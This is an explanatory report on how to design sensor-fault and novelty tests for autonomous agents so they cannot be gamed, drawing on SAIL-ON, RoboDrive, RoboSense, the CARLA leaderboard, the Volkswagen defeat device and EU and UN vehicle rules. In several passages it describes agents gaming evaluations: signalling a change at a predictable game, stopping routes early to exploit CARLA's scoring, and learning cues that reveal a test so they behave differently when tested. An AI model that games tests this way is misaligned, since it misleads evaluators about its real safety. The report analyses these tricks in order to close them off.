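DARPA's SAIL-ON program (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) funded work on agents that can cope when their world changes in ways their developers did not foresee. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) explains that the program split its participants into two groups, one that wrote software to generate changes and one that built agents. The program published a hierarchy of the kinds of change it had in mind, from new objects through new actions and relations to new rules, goals and events. Telling the delivery robot's developers that some sensor will fail, without naming the sensor or the fault, would be comparable.

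One of the program's test beds was the board game Monopoly. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe its simulator, GNOME, and the evaluation as it stood soon after a public demonstration in late 2020. A Monopoly agent reads the state of the board directly and has no sensors to corrupt, but a tester could divide a robot's test in the same way:

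| Public | Hidden |
|---|---|
| The simulator and its code | The generator used in evaluations |
| An example generator that teams could test themselves on | Its library of about 45 to 50 changes |
| The three rule-based opponents | The game $k$ in which the change begins |
| Small batches of changes from past evaluations | The rest of the library |

An agent plays a series of games, for example 40. The first few follow the normal rules, and a change applies from game $k$ on. The public examples included extra dice, tax squares that stretch over five spaces, and properties that switch color, which matters because a player must own a whole color group before building on it. Some changes are hard to see, such as a biased die. The agent has to adapt while it plays and cannot stop to retrain. The evaluators recorded how often it won before the change, after it, and near the end of the series.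 The agent also had to signal when it was confident that something had changed.

$k$ is hidden because an agent that knew it could signal in the right game without having noticed anything. Kejriwal and Thomas say that $k$ varied within a narrow range, which gives only partial protection. If $k$ always fell between 8 and 12, an agent that signaled in game 12 of every series would never be early and never more than four games late. If the change were equally likely in any of 100 games, an agent that always waited for the last game would also never be early, but it would be about 50 games late on average. Hiding the start therefore works best when the range is wide and the score counts delay. SAIL-ON did look at how quickly agents detected a change.

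Keeping the changes secret would also achieve little if the software revealed them. A new kind of property might appear in the data under an unfamiliar name, and an agent could flag the name without understanding the game any better. SAIL-ON addressed this with a good-faith rule that teams not deliberately use such cues to detect a change or adjust their play to it. Their agents could rely only on their prior model of the game and on what any player can observe. Kejriwal and Thomas describe a trial period in which the evaluators checked that each agent ran without crashing, but they describe no check that teams followed the rule.

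The same problem can arise in a sensor test. Suppose the simulator produces a blackout by setting every pixel to zero. A real camera with a covered lens still adds read noise, so a robot that looks for exact zeros could recognize every simulated blackout and miss every real one.

### How one agent fared

A team from Arizona State University and Tufts University entered an agent in these tests. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report the results that an independent evaluator gave them. Each trial had 100 games, and the change could begin in any of them. A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm beforehand. "Class" changes add new kinds of objects or actions, "attribute" changes alter values such as rents, and "representation" changes rearrange the board or its color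 groups. All figures are percentages, and the rival is the best of the other teams on that measure:

| Change | Detected | Detected, best rival | Games won | Games won, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| Class, easy | 40.0 | 20.0 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| Class, medium | 46.7 | 20.0 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Class, hard | 48.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3 | 80.0 | 70.5 | 62.3 |
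| Attribute, medium | 90.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| Attribute, hard | 75.0 | 20.0 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
| Representation, easy | 52.0 | 3.3 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| Representation, medium | 32.0 | 13.3 | 78.1 | 50.9 |
| Representation, hard | 32.0 | 20.0 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

The agent detected 85% of attribute changes on average, but only 45% of class changes and 39% of representation changes. This is unsurprising because the agent keeps a list of expected values, such as rents and the odds of each dice roll, and compares them with what it observes, so it is good at detecting changes in known values. The team had prepared for attribute changes without knowing the individual changes, and that preparation helped the agent detect them.

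Detecting a change and coping with it were quite different abilities. The agent noticed only 32% of hard representation changes, yet won more games under them than under the normal rules. It noticed 48% of hard class changes but won just 28.9% of those games, well behind its best rival. The evaluator's "hard" label is also a poor guide to what an agent will find hard.

The hidden set exposed a weakness that the team's ordinary Monopoly results would not have shown, but it gave the team little help in fixing it. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had no details of the changes behind any row of the table, so they could not say what went wrong in the hard class. They also don't give the agent's scores on the public example changes, so nobody can calculate the gap between public and hidden scores. The results also don't show how much higher the agent would have scored if the team had known the hidden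 changes in advance.

### A public list with a ban on training

The RoboDrive Challenge of 2024 did nearly the opposite. It tested perception software for self-driving cars on recorded camera and lidar data, and none of the software steered a car. The software's tasks were to find vehicles and pedestrians, map the road or estimate distances. *The RoboDrive Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports 140 teams and nearly a thousand submissions over five tracks. The test used 18 camera corruptions, including fog, frost, four kinds of blur and four kinds of noise, and three lidar failures: dropped points, dropped beams and a restricted field of view.

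Teams in the RoboDrive Challenge knew which types of corruption the test would use. The challenge's website describes the eighteen corruptions by group and refers teams to three 2023 projects with public code for implementation details. The first phase opened on 15 January 2024 and the second on 1 April, according to RoboDrivers' *ICRA 2024* (2024), the page for one of the tracks. It is uncertain when the organizers first posted the list, because the current website also names the winners, so it was edited after the challenge ended. But the rules banned the use of the listed types, which only makes sense if teams could know them, and one winning team chose its training images to avoid overlap with the test.

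The website was less clear about sensor failures. It listed lost camera frames, lost camera views and the loss of the roof lidar's view, but the three cases Kong and colleagues define in their report are all partial lidar failures. A team that relied on this announcement would have expected a somewhat different test.

Teams also downloaded the corrupted inputs, ran their software on their own machines and uploaded the answers to a server for scoring. In *About the split file of phase2*, posted in the depth-estimation track's forum on 26 April, five days before the competition closed, xzy212 (2024) mentions having downloaded the second-phase data and asks about a missing file. A team with the data can look at the images, see how dense the fog is and adjust its software accordingly. The scoring, and presumably the correct answers, stayed on the server.

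Protection against gaming therefore depended on a ban on using the benchmark's corruption and failure types, including any elementary operation that forms part of one. The rules also banned extra training data. To enforce them, the organizers required every team to submit code that reproduced its results and said they would verify each team's training and evaluation by hand. This is stricter than ImageNet-C, which relies on voluntary restraint and disclosure.

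Kong and colleagues restate the ban in their report but do not say what the checks found or whether anyone was disqualified, so it is hard to tell how well the ban worked. Some of the winning methods come close to the forbidden operations. In the track on sensor failures, the winning team thinned out lidar scans during training, and the third-placed team masked camera images and reduced the lidar data to imitate missing beams. Dropped points and dropped beams were two of the three lidar failures in the test. The organizers may have judged these methods different enough from the forbidden operations, but their report gives no reasons.

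A ban on named corruptions also leaves teams free to train on similar ones. DeepVision, which won the track on detecting objects from camera images, trained on images after randomly cutting off some spatial frequencies and rescaling others. Cutting off high frequencies blurs an image, and four of the 18 test corruptions were blurs, so the method may have helped with blur in the way that training on overlaid images did. Two teams in the depth-estimation track cleaned up the test images before analyzing them, one with a ready-made restoration network. They didn't need to train their own depth software on noise if another network had already learned to remove it.

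Kong and colleagues published a score for every corruption. The detection track used a composite score from 0 to 100 that combines finding objects with estimating their position, size and speed. A selection for the two leading teams and the organizers' baseline, BEVFormer:

| Corruption | Baseline | DeepVision | Ponyville |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 20.6 | 71.2 | 70.6 |
| Color quantization | 26.9 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
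| Zoom blur | 6.4 | 37.1 | 18.8 |
| Fog | 21.4 | 36.7 | 37.5 |
| Brightness | 28.5 | 39.5 | 43.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 35.0 | 45.3 | 44.8 |
| Average of all 18 | 22.8 | 52.1 | 50.2 |

The best average is more than twice the baseline's, but the gains range from 10 points on elastic distortion to 51 on Gaussian noise. More than half of DeepVision's lead over Ponyville comes from zoom blur alone. An outsider who saw only the averages would miss both facts. Next year's teams can also use the scores for each corruption to see where they could still gain points, and that year's teams could have done the same if the server displayed those scores while the contest was open.

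It is unclear how much of the improvement reflects greater robustness. The tables contain no scores on clean images, and several winners replaced the baseline's vision network with a much larger one already trained on huge image collections, which would probably do better on clean images too. There is also no hidden family to compare with, since every corruption in the test was on the list. Kong and colleagues give a second score for the same baseline, 31.2 instead of 22.8, on what they call their robustness evaluation set. If that score is from the first phase, the second phase was about 8 points harder for the unchanged baseline. Correcting for difficulty requires that difference and the teams' own first-phase scores, but the result tables don't include the teams' scores.

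### Two phases with a hidden final

RoboSense, held in 2025, extended the contest from cars to drones, four-legged robots and indoor navigation. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases. From June to August, teams explored the tasks, reproduced the baselines and built early models. In August and September, they submitted final systems, which the organizers ranked on hidden test sets.

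The hidden part differed from track to track. In the track on drones that match written descriptions to aerial photographs, the final test used 190 categories of places that had not appeared in training or in the first phase. In the track on detecting objects with lidar, teams had to transfer a detector from cars to drones in the first phase and from cars to four-legged robots in the second. In both tracks, developers could use the first phase to practice for the task but not for the particular test.

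The track closest to a sensor test evaluated vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models had to say what a car's cameras showed, what would happen next and what the car should do. The first phase apparently used the original images and the second used corrupted ones. Teams seem to have had the second-phase images too, as in RoboDrive, so the hidden part was the answers. The final score weighted the first phase at 0.2 and the second at 0.8.

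A weight of 0.2 sounds harmless, but it decided prizes. The scores below are percentages, and the last column ranks all eleven teams by the second phase alone:

| Team | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Final score | Final place | Place on Phase 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TQL | 63.4 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 1 | 1 |
| UCAS-CSU | 66.1 | 56.8 | 58.6 | 2 | 3 |
| AutoRobots | 57.2 | 58.4 | 58.1 | 3 | 2 |
| CVML | 59.4 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 4 | 8 |
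| UQMM | 53.3 | 54.1 | 53.9 | 5 | 6 (tied) |
| ECNU | 50.4 | 54.3 | 53.5 | 7 | 5 |
| TJJT | 42.7 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 9 | 4 |
| Baseline | 42.5 | 43.7 | 43.5 | – | – |

The organizers named five winners. If they had counted only the hidden second phase, TJJT and ECNU would have won instead of CVML and UQMM. The track on moving politely among people ranked teams on the second phase alone. One of its five winners, CityU-ASL, scored 40.0 in the first phase and 69.4 in the second, and would not have been among the winners if the first phase had carried a weight of 0.2. Counting an exploratory phase rewards teams that were strong early on, and teams may reasonably see that as a reason not to experiment.

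The score changes between the two phases don't measure the effect of exposure, because the second phase added a category of questions and, it seems, the corruptions themselves. Teams were also free to change their systems between phases, and CVML switched to another way of prompting its model. UCAS-CSU dropped by 9.4 points while the baseline rose by 1.2, a corrected gap of 10.6 points, and AutoRobots has a gap of zero. To measure the public-hidden gap, the organizers would have had to run each final system on both sets.

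In the navigation track, CityU-ASL used a systematic search to tune its agent's reward settings and reports that the best version reached its goal in 77.0% of episodes. The official second-phase result was 64.4%. The team does not name the scenes behind the higher figure in its description, so part of the difference may be due to scene difficulty. Still, a hidden set can reveal a drop of this size when a developer has picked the best of many versions by their scores on familiar scenes.

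The "Corruption" column in the results for the driving questions, which appears only in the second phase, is easy to misread. Kong and colleagues do not define it where they present the results. It most likely scores questions about what is wrong with the image, since the team descriptions refer to "corruption detection" and to accuracy in identifying corruptions. TQL scored 100% in this column, and UCAS-CSU and AutoRobots scored 99.04%. The eleven teams' scores are all multiples of 1/104, which suggests that there were 104 such questions and that a score of 99.04% means one wrong answer.

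Recognizing a corruption such as fog is much easier than understanding the scene despite it. TQL identified every corruption but answered only 53.1% of the multiple-choice questions about the scene correctly, compared with 78.6% for the untrained baseline. The baseline also identified 81.7% of the corruptions, while UQMM, which had trained on 15 types of synthetic corruption, identified 51.9%. That training would have broken RoboDrive's rules, but the organizers describe UQMM among the winning methods without objection, so the ban evidently did not apply to this track.

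### A public formula and an early stop

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard. The organizers publish the simulator, the types of traffic scenario and a set of practice routes, but they test submitted agents on hidden routes. Each team may submit up to 20 times a month, so it learns something about the hidden routes from its scores. The scoring formula is public, and in version 2.0 of the leaderboard it had a flaw that teams could exploit without knowing any hidden routes.

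The score for a route was the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor started at 1, and every infraction multiplied it by a number below 1, for instance 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. Suppose an agent commits infractions at random, $\lambda$ per kilometer on average, and each one multiplies the score by $p$. After $x$ kilometers of a route of length $L$, the expected score is

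$$S(x) = 100\,\frac{x}{L}\,e^{-\lambda(1-p)x}$$

The first factor grows steadily, but the second shrinks exponentially, so the product has a peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x^* = \frac{1}{\lambda(1-p)}$$

An agent that hits a vehicle every 2 km on average has $\lambda = 0.5$ and $p = 0.6$. On a 10 km route, its expected score is 18.4 if it stops at 5 km, the best stopping point, and 13.5 if it drives to the end. Teams learned to raise their scores by making their agents stop early. The best stopping point is later for agents that collide less often, and an agent with fewer than 0.25 collisions per kilometer can expect its highest score on this route by finishing it.

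A team needs only the formula and its agent's infraction rate to find its stopping point, and it can estimate that rate on the practice routes. Keeping the routes secret did not prevent the trick, because it works on any long route.

Version 2.1 changed the scoring formula. The flaw came from multiplying penalties, and other ways of combining them avoid it. If the penalty factor were $1/(1+cn)$ after $n$ infractions, with $c$ a constant, the score after $x$ kilometers would be roughly

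$$S(x) \approx \frac{100\,x/L}{1 + c\lambda x}$$

which rises with every kilometer driven. With $c = 0.7$, the same agent would score about 18 for stopping at 5 km and 22 for completing the route. The delivery robot's scoring rule is already safe from this particular trick, since a parcel that never arrives counts as a failure.

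## How do vehicle regulators keep a known test from being gamed?

A vehicle regulator can't keep its requirements secret the way a contest organizer can keep its routes secret, because the requirements are law. Manufacturers can therefore design cars to meet them. The regulator can still leave some details of the test open. European regulators learned from diesel cars that manufacturers can game a test when every detail is fixed in advance.

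### The diesel test and its replacement

For many years, the EU based its exhaust gas limits on a laboratory test. The car's driven wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a fixed speed profile for 1,180 seconds, covering about 11 km. Manufacturers knew the required speed at every second.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected laboratory tests. According to the agency's notice, the software's inputs included the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, for example, the wheels turn on rollers for many minutes while nobody steers. When the inputs matched a test, the software ran the full exhaust treatment. At other times it cut the treatment back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.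 Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

The cheating depended on a cue that distinguished the test from normal driving and on a benefit from reducing exhaust treatment outside the test. Full treatment can increase fuel use or consume a fluid that the owner has to refill. EU law already banned such "defeat devices", but the ban had little effect while official tests took place under conditions that the software could recognize. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring the cars' emissions with portable instruments on ordinary roads.

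From September 2017, the EU required new car types to pass an on-road test as well. The law limits the trip without prescribing its exact course. The drive lasts 90 to 120 minutes and includes at least 16 km each of urban, rural and motorway driving. The law also limits temperature, altitude and how aggressively the driver accelerates, so a tester cannot fail a car by driving it unreasonably. At first, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because portable instruments are less exact. The EU kept a laboratory test with a fixed speed profile, which still allows cars to be compared.

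A manufacturer can also exploit a published range without recognizing the test. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice classed Volkswagen software as a defeat device. The software reduced part of the exhaust treatment when the outside temperature was below 15°C or above 33°C. The laboratory test took place between those temperatures, but much of a European winter is colder than 15°C. The equivalent in the delivery robot would be a program that copes with camera freezes of up to 8 seconds, the longest in the published list, but keeps driving blind if a freeze lasts longer.

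### From exhaust gases to sensor faults

A robot could recognize its test in much the same way. Sensor corruption that always starts ten seconds into the test is as good a cue as a motionless steering wheel, and varying the start time removes that cue. An agent that learns from experience can also pick up such a cue without anyone programming it to, so a regulator who searched the code for a defeat device might find nothing.

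Simulation has no full equivalent of the on-road test. That test took the car off the rollers, which removed the cue that it was being tested, whereas a robot that faces new fault times and severities is still in the same simulator. To repeat what the EU did for exhaust gases, a tester would have to cause faults on a real robot, because faults can be too rare to wait for. If a camera froze once in 1,000 hours, only about one two-hour drive in 500 would include a freeze.

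Robot makers also usually have less motive than carmakers to game a test. Keeping exhaust clean has drawbacks on every trip, but a robot that has learned to handle a frozen camera can keep that skill with almost none. Caution is an exception, because a robot that stops whenever an image looks wrong delivers fewer parcels. A company could therefore be tempted to make the robot more cautious in the test than at work.

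### What EU law publishes about automated driving

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles within a fixed area or cars that park themselves. It publishes some of its limits to the second decimal place. If another road user cuts in front of the vehicle, the vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is above a threshold:

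$$\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed and $\beta$ is the vehicle's maximum deceleration, 6 m/s² if all passengers are seated and belted. The vehicle has $\rho = 0.1$ s to start braking and $\tau = 0.3$ s to reach full braking. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the threshold is 1.41 s, or a gap of about 20 m. The rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 s before cutting in.

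A developer could tune a vehicle to exactly this limit, so the European Commission also regulates what the vehicle does beyond it. In a tighter cut-in, the vehicle may switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity only if the manufacturer can show that this is safer for everyone involved. The same condition applies when pedestrians cross faster than 5 km/h or cyclists cross faster than 15 km/h. A test suite could likewise publish its severity range and require safe behavior beyond it, which would rule out a robot that drives on blindly after 8 seconds.

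The 2022 text is much less specific about sensor faults. The vehicle must diagnose its own faults and, if it can no longer drive properly, stop in the safest possible place. Testers check this by feeding the system false signals that imitate an internal failure in "any individual unit". The manufacturer must also demonstrate that the vehicle's perception is robust to faulty sensor data. The regulation doesn't specify noise models, severities or start times. Its template for reporting the results uses the phrase "single failure", so authorities may well never test two faults at once.

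The amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds specific sensor tests for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking space at no more than 30 km/h. In separate tests, testers cover the sensors that watch the car's path while it is driving, interrupt a sensor's data connection, and cut the wireless link to the car park's equipment. They also place objects that sensors find difficult, such as very uniform or reflective ones, "randomly in the driving trajectory". The car has to stop for an object the size of the smallest person the system can detect in up to eight listed places, including the first metre of a ramp.

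These are public corruption families, and they are fairly easy to notice because a covered camera produces an obviously strange image and a cut connection produces none. The valet parking list omits frozen frames, delayed scans and drifting readings, which look plausible to the software. In the robot-arm experiments described earlier, the arm did worse when its wrist camera froze than when the camera went black. An authority could probably still test a frozen frame under the general clause on false signals, but a manufacturer that prepared only for the named faults would not expect it.

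The manufacturer also defines part of its own test. For valet parking, it specifies the safety distance, the top speed and the size of the smallest relevant object. If it declares that its system detects nothing smaller than an adult, the test objects become larger and easier to see, although the authority does not have to accept that limit as safe.

### What the authority chooses

The European Commission's 2022 regulation has the clearest wording on variation. It requires that the approval authority "shall define different combinations of test parameters", such as the vehicle's speed, the target's type and position, and the lane's curvature. The listed scenarios are a minimum, and the authority can request more within the conditions the manufacturer designed the vehicle for. For valet parking, the authority can set the pass and fail criteria and "may choose to require tests with additional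 conditions".

Neither text prohibits telling the manufacturer about these choices beforehand, and some provisions make complete surprise unlikely. The manufacturer and the authority decide together where physical tests take place, and the authority may watch tests instead of running them. The manufacturer may therefore learn the exact conditions in advance, but usually after it has designed the vehicle. The authority must record the parameters it chose so that others can trace and repeat the test.

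| Part of the test | Published in EU law | Chosen by the authority | Supplied by the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Minimum list of traffic scenarios | Additional scenarios | The conditions in which the vehicle will operate |
| Sensor faults | Fault in any single unit; covered or disconnected sensors for valet parking | Points to check after reading the safety documents | Analysis of possible failures |
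| Settings | Limits for cut-ins, pedestrians and cyclists | Combinations of speed, target, position and curvature | Smallest object and safety distance for valet parking |
| Simulator | Requirements for its credibility | Physical tests to check it | The simulator and proof that it is realistic |
| Pass criteria | Performance requirements | Criteria for valet parking | Acceptable level of overall risk, with reasons |

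Vehicle manufacturers build and run their own simulators, whereas a testing body runs the simulator for the delivery robot. A regulator that wanted to test a vehicle with hidden simulated faults would therefore need access to the manufacturer's simulator, or would have to give the manufacturer the test conditions. The European Commission focuses instead on whether the simulator can be trusted. Manufacturers must compare its results with real measurements, estimate its errors and document its limits in a "simulation handbook". If the simulator uses random draws, the manufacturer must be able to repeat a run exactly, which in practice means keeping the seeds. The Commission also does not allow approval based on simulation alone.

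Much of the disclosure goes from the manufacturer to the regulator. The manufacturer describes the system, its sensors and how it responds to failures. It may keep its most sensitive analyses on its own premises, but must let inspectors examine them. If these documents show that a vehicle relies heavily on one lidar, an inspector can choose a fault in that lidar, which may reveal more than a random fault.

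No series of tests could establish the overall level of safety that EU law aims at. The regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible criterion. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than $10^{-7}$ per hour, a manufacturer would need

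$$T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{10^{-7}} \approx 30 \text{ million hours}$$

without a single death. That is about 3,400 vehicles driving day and night for a year.

The law therefore requires checks to continue after approval. Manufacturers must report serious accidents without delay and submit a yearly report showing that their vehicles perform on the road as they did in the pre-sale assessment. A similar comparison exposed the diesel software, but here the manufacturer collects the data itself. Authorities can ask for the data behind the report.

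### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, explains that countries voted twice because the same requirements belong to two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, to which the United States, Canada and China belong, has no such mutual recognition.

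The rules under the 1958 agreement, draft Regulation No. 185, are not yet in force. The Secretary-General received the text on 28 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). It will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months. This timing is consistent with what UNECE official François Guichard told AFP, that he expected the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

The UN rules depend less on fixed tests than the exhaust rules do. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them told the World Forum that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is the manufacturer's evidence-backed argument that its vehicle is safe enough. Without a standard test course, a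 manufacturer has less opportunity to tune its vehicle to the test. But the manufacturer also selects much of the evidence, so an assessor has to look for what was left out.

Assessors can check the evidence with their own "confirmatory" tests. Under a proposed explanation of this provision, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, assessors can choose scenarios based on the system's description and the claims in the safety case. The tests can be virtual if the simulator is suitable, and they can go beyond the conditions the manufacturer designed the vehicle for. The summary includes no duty to keep the chosen scenarios from the manufacturer, though it may omit such a clause. The June amendments to the version for the 1998 agreement, in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), require manufacturers to document each simulator's scope and limits.

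### A proposal to ask for missing scenarios

*ADS* (2026), a proposal published by the engineering standards body SAE on 27 April 2026, would spell out what an assessor may do. The assessor could identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence, tell the manufacturer about them and request additional tests "under agreed upon protocols". The assessor could also vary the starting conditions, the range of settings or the assumed environment, including at and beyond the limits of the vehicle's intended use.

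SAE's stated reason was to verify that the manufacturer's evidence is representative and can support the safety case. The proposal also protects the manufacturer by saying that variations should be reasonable, suit the simulators available, and either allow comparison with the earlier results or have a clear expected outcome. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a companion proposal dated two days earlier, says confirmatory testing is meant to verify that the manufacturer's own tests are accurate, except for road tests that nobody can repeat exactly.

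Under SAE's procedure, a manufacturer could not predict the extra scenarios while preparing its first set of evidence, but it would then learn them and could adjust its software before running them. An assessor could prevent this by requiring the manufacturer to lock its software version before learning the extra scenarios. For the delivery robot, a tester would first receive the finished program, then ask for a gyroscope fault during a camera freeze and compare the result with the robot's scores on each fault alone.

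In Bangkok between 27 April and 1 May, the drafting group discussed proposals on scenario testing, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The group's status report of 13 May, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, lists three proposals it had accepted since January, and neither of SAE's is among them. The group was also writing a guidance document to explain the rules without adding obligations, and the draft covers approaches to confirmatory testing. SAE's wording may have been included in that document, but the status report does not show whether it was.

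### Predictability and equal treatment

Manufacturers' best-documented complaint is that rules differ between countries. AFP reports that they feared vehicles developed for one market could be blocked from others. According to UNECE, OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, welcomed the UN rules in March and asked for further harmonization. Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in safe autonomy, says in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) that fragmented approaches have caused confusion and extra work for developers.

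The same argument applies to tests that vary from one vehicle to the next. Suppose a vehicle fails in 5% of the conditions an authority may choose, and the authority draws 10 of them at random. The vehicle passes all ten with a probability of $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. Two identical vehicles would receive different verdicts in 48% of cases, and a manufacturer could fairly attribute the difference to luck. With 60 draws, the vehicle passes only 5% of the time and the verdicts differ in 9% of cases. More draws make the test harder to game and fairer. They are expensive on a test track but cheap in simulation, so a simulated sensor test can vary its conditions with less unfairness than a regulator can.

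Regulators mostly answer that common rules serve both manufacturers and the public. UNECE promised "clarity for manufacturers, confidence for consumers" in a statement carried in WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Richard Damm, who chairs the working party behind the rules, told AFP that the regulation "is not a compromise on safety". He was responding to concern that regulators had weakened the rules to win over every major market, not to a complaint about surprise tests.

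EU law lets the authority vary its tests but holds every manufacturer to the same performance requirements, which they can all read. The variations must stay within the conditions for which the manufacturer says it designed the vehicle. The authority also records its choices, so a manufacturer that fails can repeat the test and contest the result.

Authorities may not be equally strict. Under mutual recognition, a manufacturer can get approval from an authority that habitually chooses easy combinations, then sell the vehicle in countries whose own authorities would have chosen harder ones. The UN guidance document is meant to reduce such differences, and its aims, according to GlobalAutoRegs, include consistent application by manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies. But if the guidance made every authority choose the same combinations, manufacturers could prepare for those alone.

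## Which parts can be published without weakening the test?

EU vehicle law publicly specifies what a car must do and lets the approval authority choose the exact test conditions. The body that tests the delivery robot can divide its suite differently, so it needs a criterion for deciding which parts to publish. A workable criterion is that it can publish a part if the best way for developers to exploit that knowledge is to give the agent the robustness that the test measures.

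A tester can publish a detail if the easiest way for a developer to raise the score with it also makes the robot better outside the test. A developer who learns that the robot's camera can freeze has to make the robot notice stale images and manage without them, which is also useful in a real corridor. If the developer also learns that the freeze always starts at a fixed time, making the robot creep at that time raises the score with less work but doesn't help it handle a real freeze. The tester can therefore publish that the camera can freeze, but not when the freeze starts.

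The criterion is a prediction about developers, so a tester can check it by publishing a part and later measuring the public-hidden gap. The answer can differ between developers. The ImageNet-C list was public for both AugMix and Patch Gaussian, but AugMix improved robustness to new corruptions far more. The tester also has to judge everything it plans to publish together, because one part can reveal more when combined with others. The delivery robot's scoring rule reveals little by itself, but a developer who also has the list of conditions and the threshold can work out which families the robot can neglect.

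### The parts one by one

| Part | What a developer does with it | What withholding it costs | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor interface | Connects the agent to the signals | Agents misread the data for reasons unrelated to robustness | Yes |
| Simulator | Trains and debugs | Outsiders cannot find its errors | Yes, but test in other buildings |
| Basic noise formulas | Trains on the noise or filters it out | Nobody can judge whether the noise is realistic | Yes, with correlated versions |
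| Standard failure modes | Trains on them and writes fallback behavior | Teams may overlook faults that operators know well | Yes |
| Severity definitions | Chooses a range for training | Nobody can compare two suites | Yes, with safe behavior required beyond the range |
| Scoring rule | Maximizes it | Developers have to guess how to trade speed against caution | Yes, after a search for shortcuts |
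| Pass threshold | Decides when the agent is good enough | The tester could move it after seeing the scores | Yes |
| Practice set | Finds bugs and tracks progress | Bugs first appear in the official run | Yes, but leave it out of the score |
| Reference results | Checks the installation | A faulty set-up looks like a weak agent | Yes, for the practice set |

The sensor interface is the easiest part to publish, though its data can contain traces of the simulation. When the simulated camera freezes, the robot receives images that are identical in every pixel. Two real images of the same scene differ slightly because of noise, so a program that looks for identical images detects the freeze at once. This is a legitimate skill because the same check works on a real robot, where a freeze often means that the software is resending the last stored image. Reading a "fault = 1" data field would not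 be legitimate unless the real sensor sends one.

Publishing the simulator lets outsiders find mistakes such as the wrong delays in *Alpha*, but publishing the building used in the test could weaken the test. A robot that has practiced a million deliveries in that building can find its way from memory when its camera fails, but it can't do the same in a customer's office. The tester can avoid this problem by releasing a few buildings for practice and using others in the test.

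Noise formulas are in textbooks, so hiding them would disadvantage only the teams that didn't look them up. The exploitable detail is that most suites draw a fresh error for every reading. Suppose the robot stands still and averages $n$ lidar readings of the same wall, each with an error of spread $\sigma$. If each error has correlation $\rho$ with the one before it, and the correlation fades as $\rho^k$ over $k$ readings, the variance of the average is

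$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho^k\right]$$

If 20 readings have independent errors ($\rho = 0$) with a spread of 5 cm, their average is off by about 1.1 cm. With $\rho = 0.9$, it is off by about 3.7 cm. A developer who knows the errors are independent can raise the score by averaging, but most of that gain disappears on a sensor whose errors persist from one reading to the next. If the published family includes both kinds of noise, the robot has to handle errors that averaging doesn't remove.

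Public code for image corruptions is already easy to get. MMDetection is a software library for detecting objects in images, and its robustness-testing guide, *Corruption Benchmarking*, gives a one-line command that installs 15 corruptions. The guide also includes a script that tests them at five severities and a table of reference results, so a developer could train on all 15. Training on standard failure modes, such as blackouts and dropped lidar points, is mostly welcome because robots will meet these faults at work and such training produced large gains in earlier experiments. The names and formulas can be public if the tester still varies the settings and the schedule.

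The same applies to severity. The units and scale can always be public, and the upper limit can be too if the robot has to stop safely when a fault exceeds it.

A scoring rule meets the criterion only if the behavior the tester wants earns the highest score. CARLA's multiplied penalties failed because they rewarded agents for stopping early. A tester can look for such shortcuts before publication by running bad agents, such as one that never moves, one that always moves very slowly, and one that abandons the task at the first odd image. If any of them outscores an agent that properly attempts the task, the rule needs repair. The delivery robot's rule also needs a minimum for each family. With a minimum of 60%, a robot could still pass after failing eight conditions, but no more than two of them could be in the same family.

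The tester can publish the pass threshold. Some developers may stop improving once they reach it, but they will have done what the tester declared sufficient. If a threshold of, say, 80% is not safe enough, the tester should raise it. Keeping the threshold secret would let the tester set it after seeing the scores, and so choose which companies pass.

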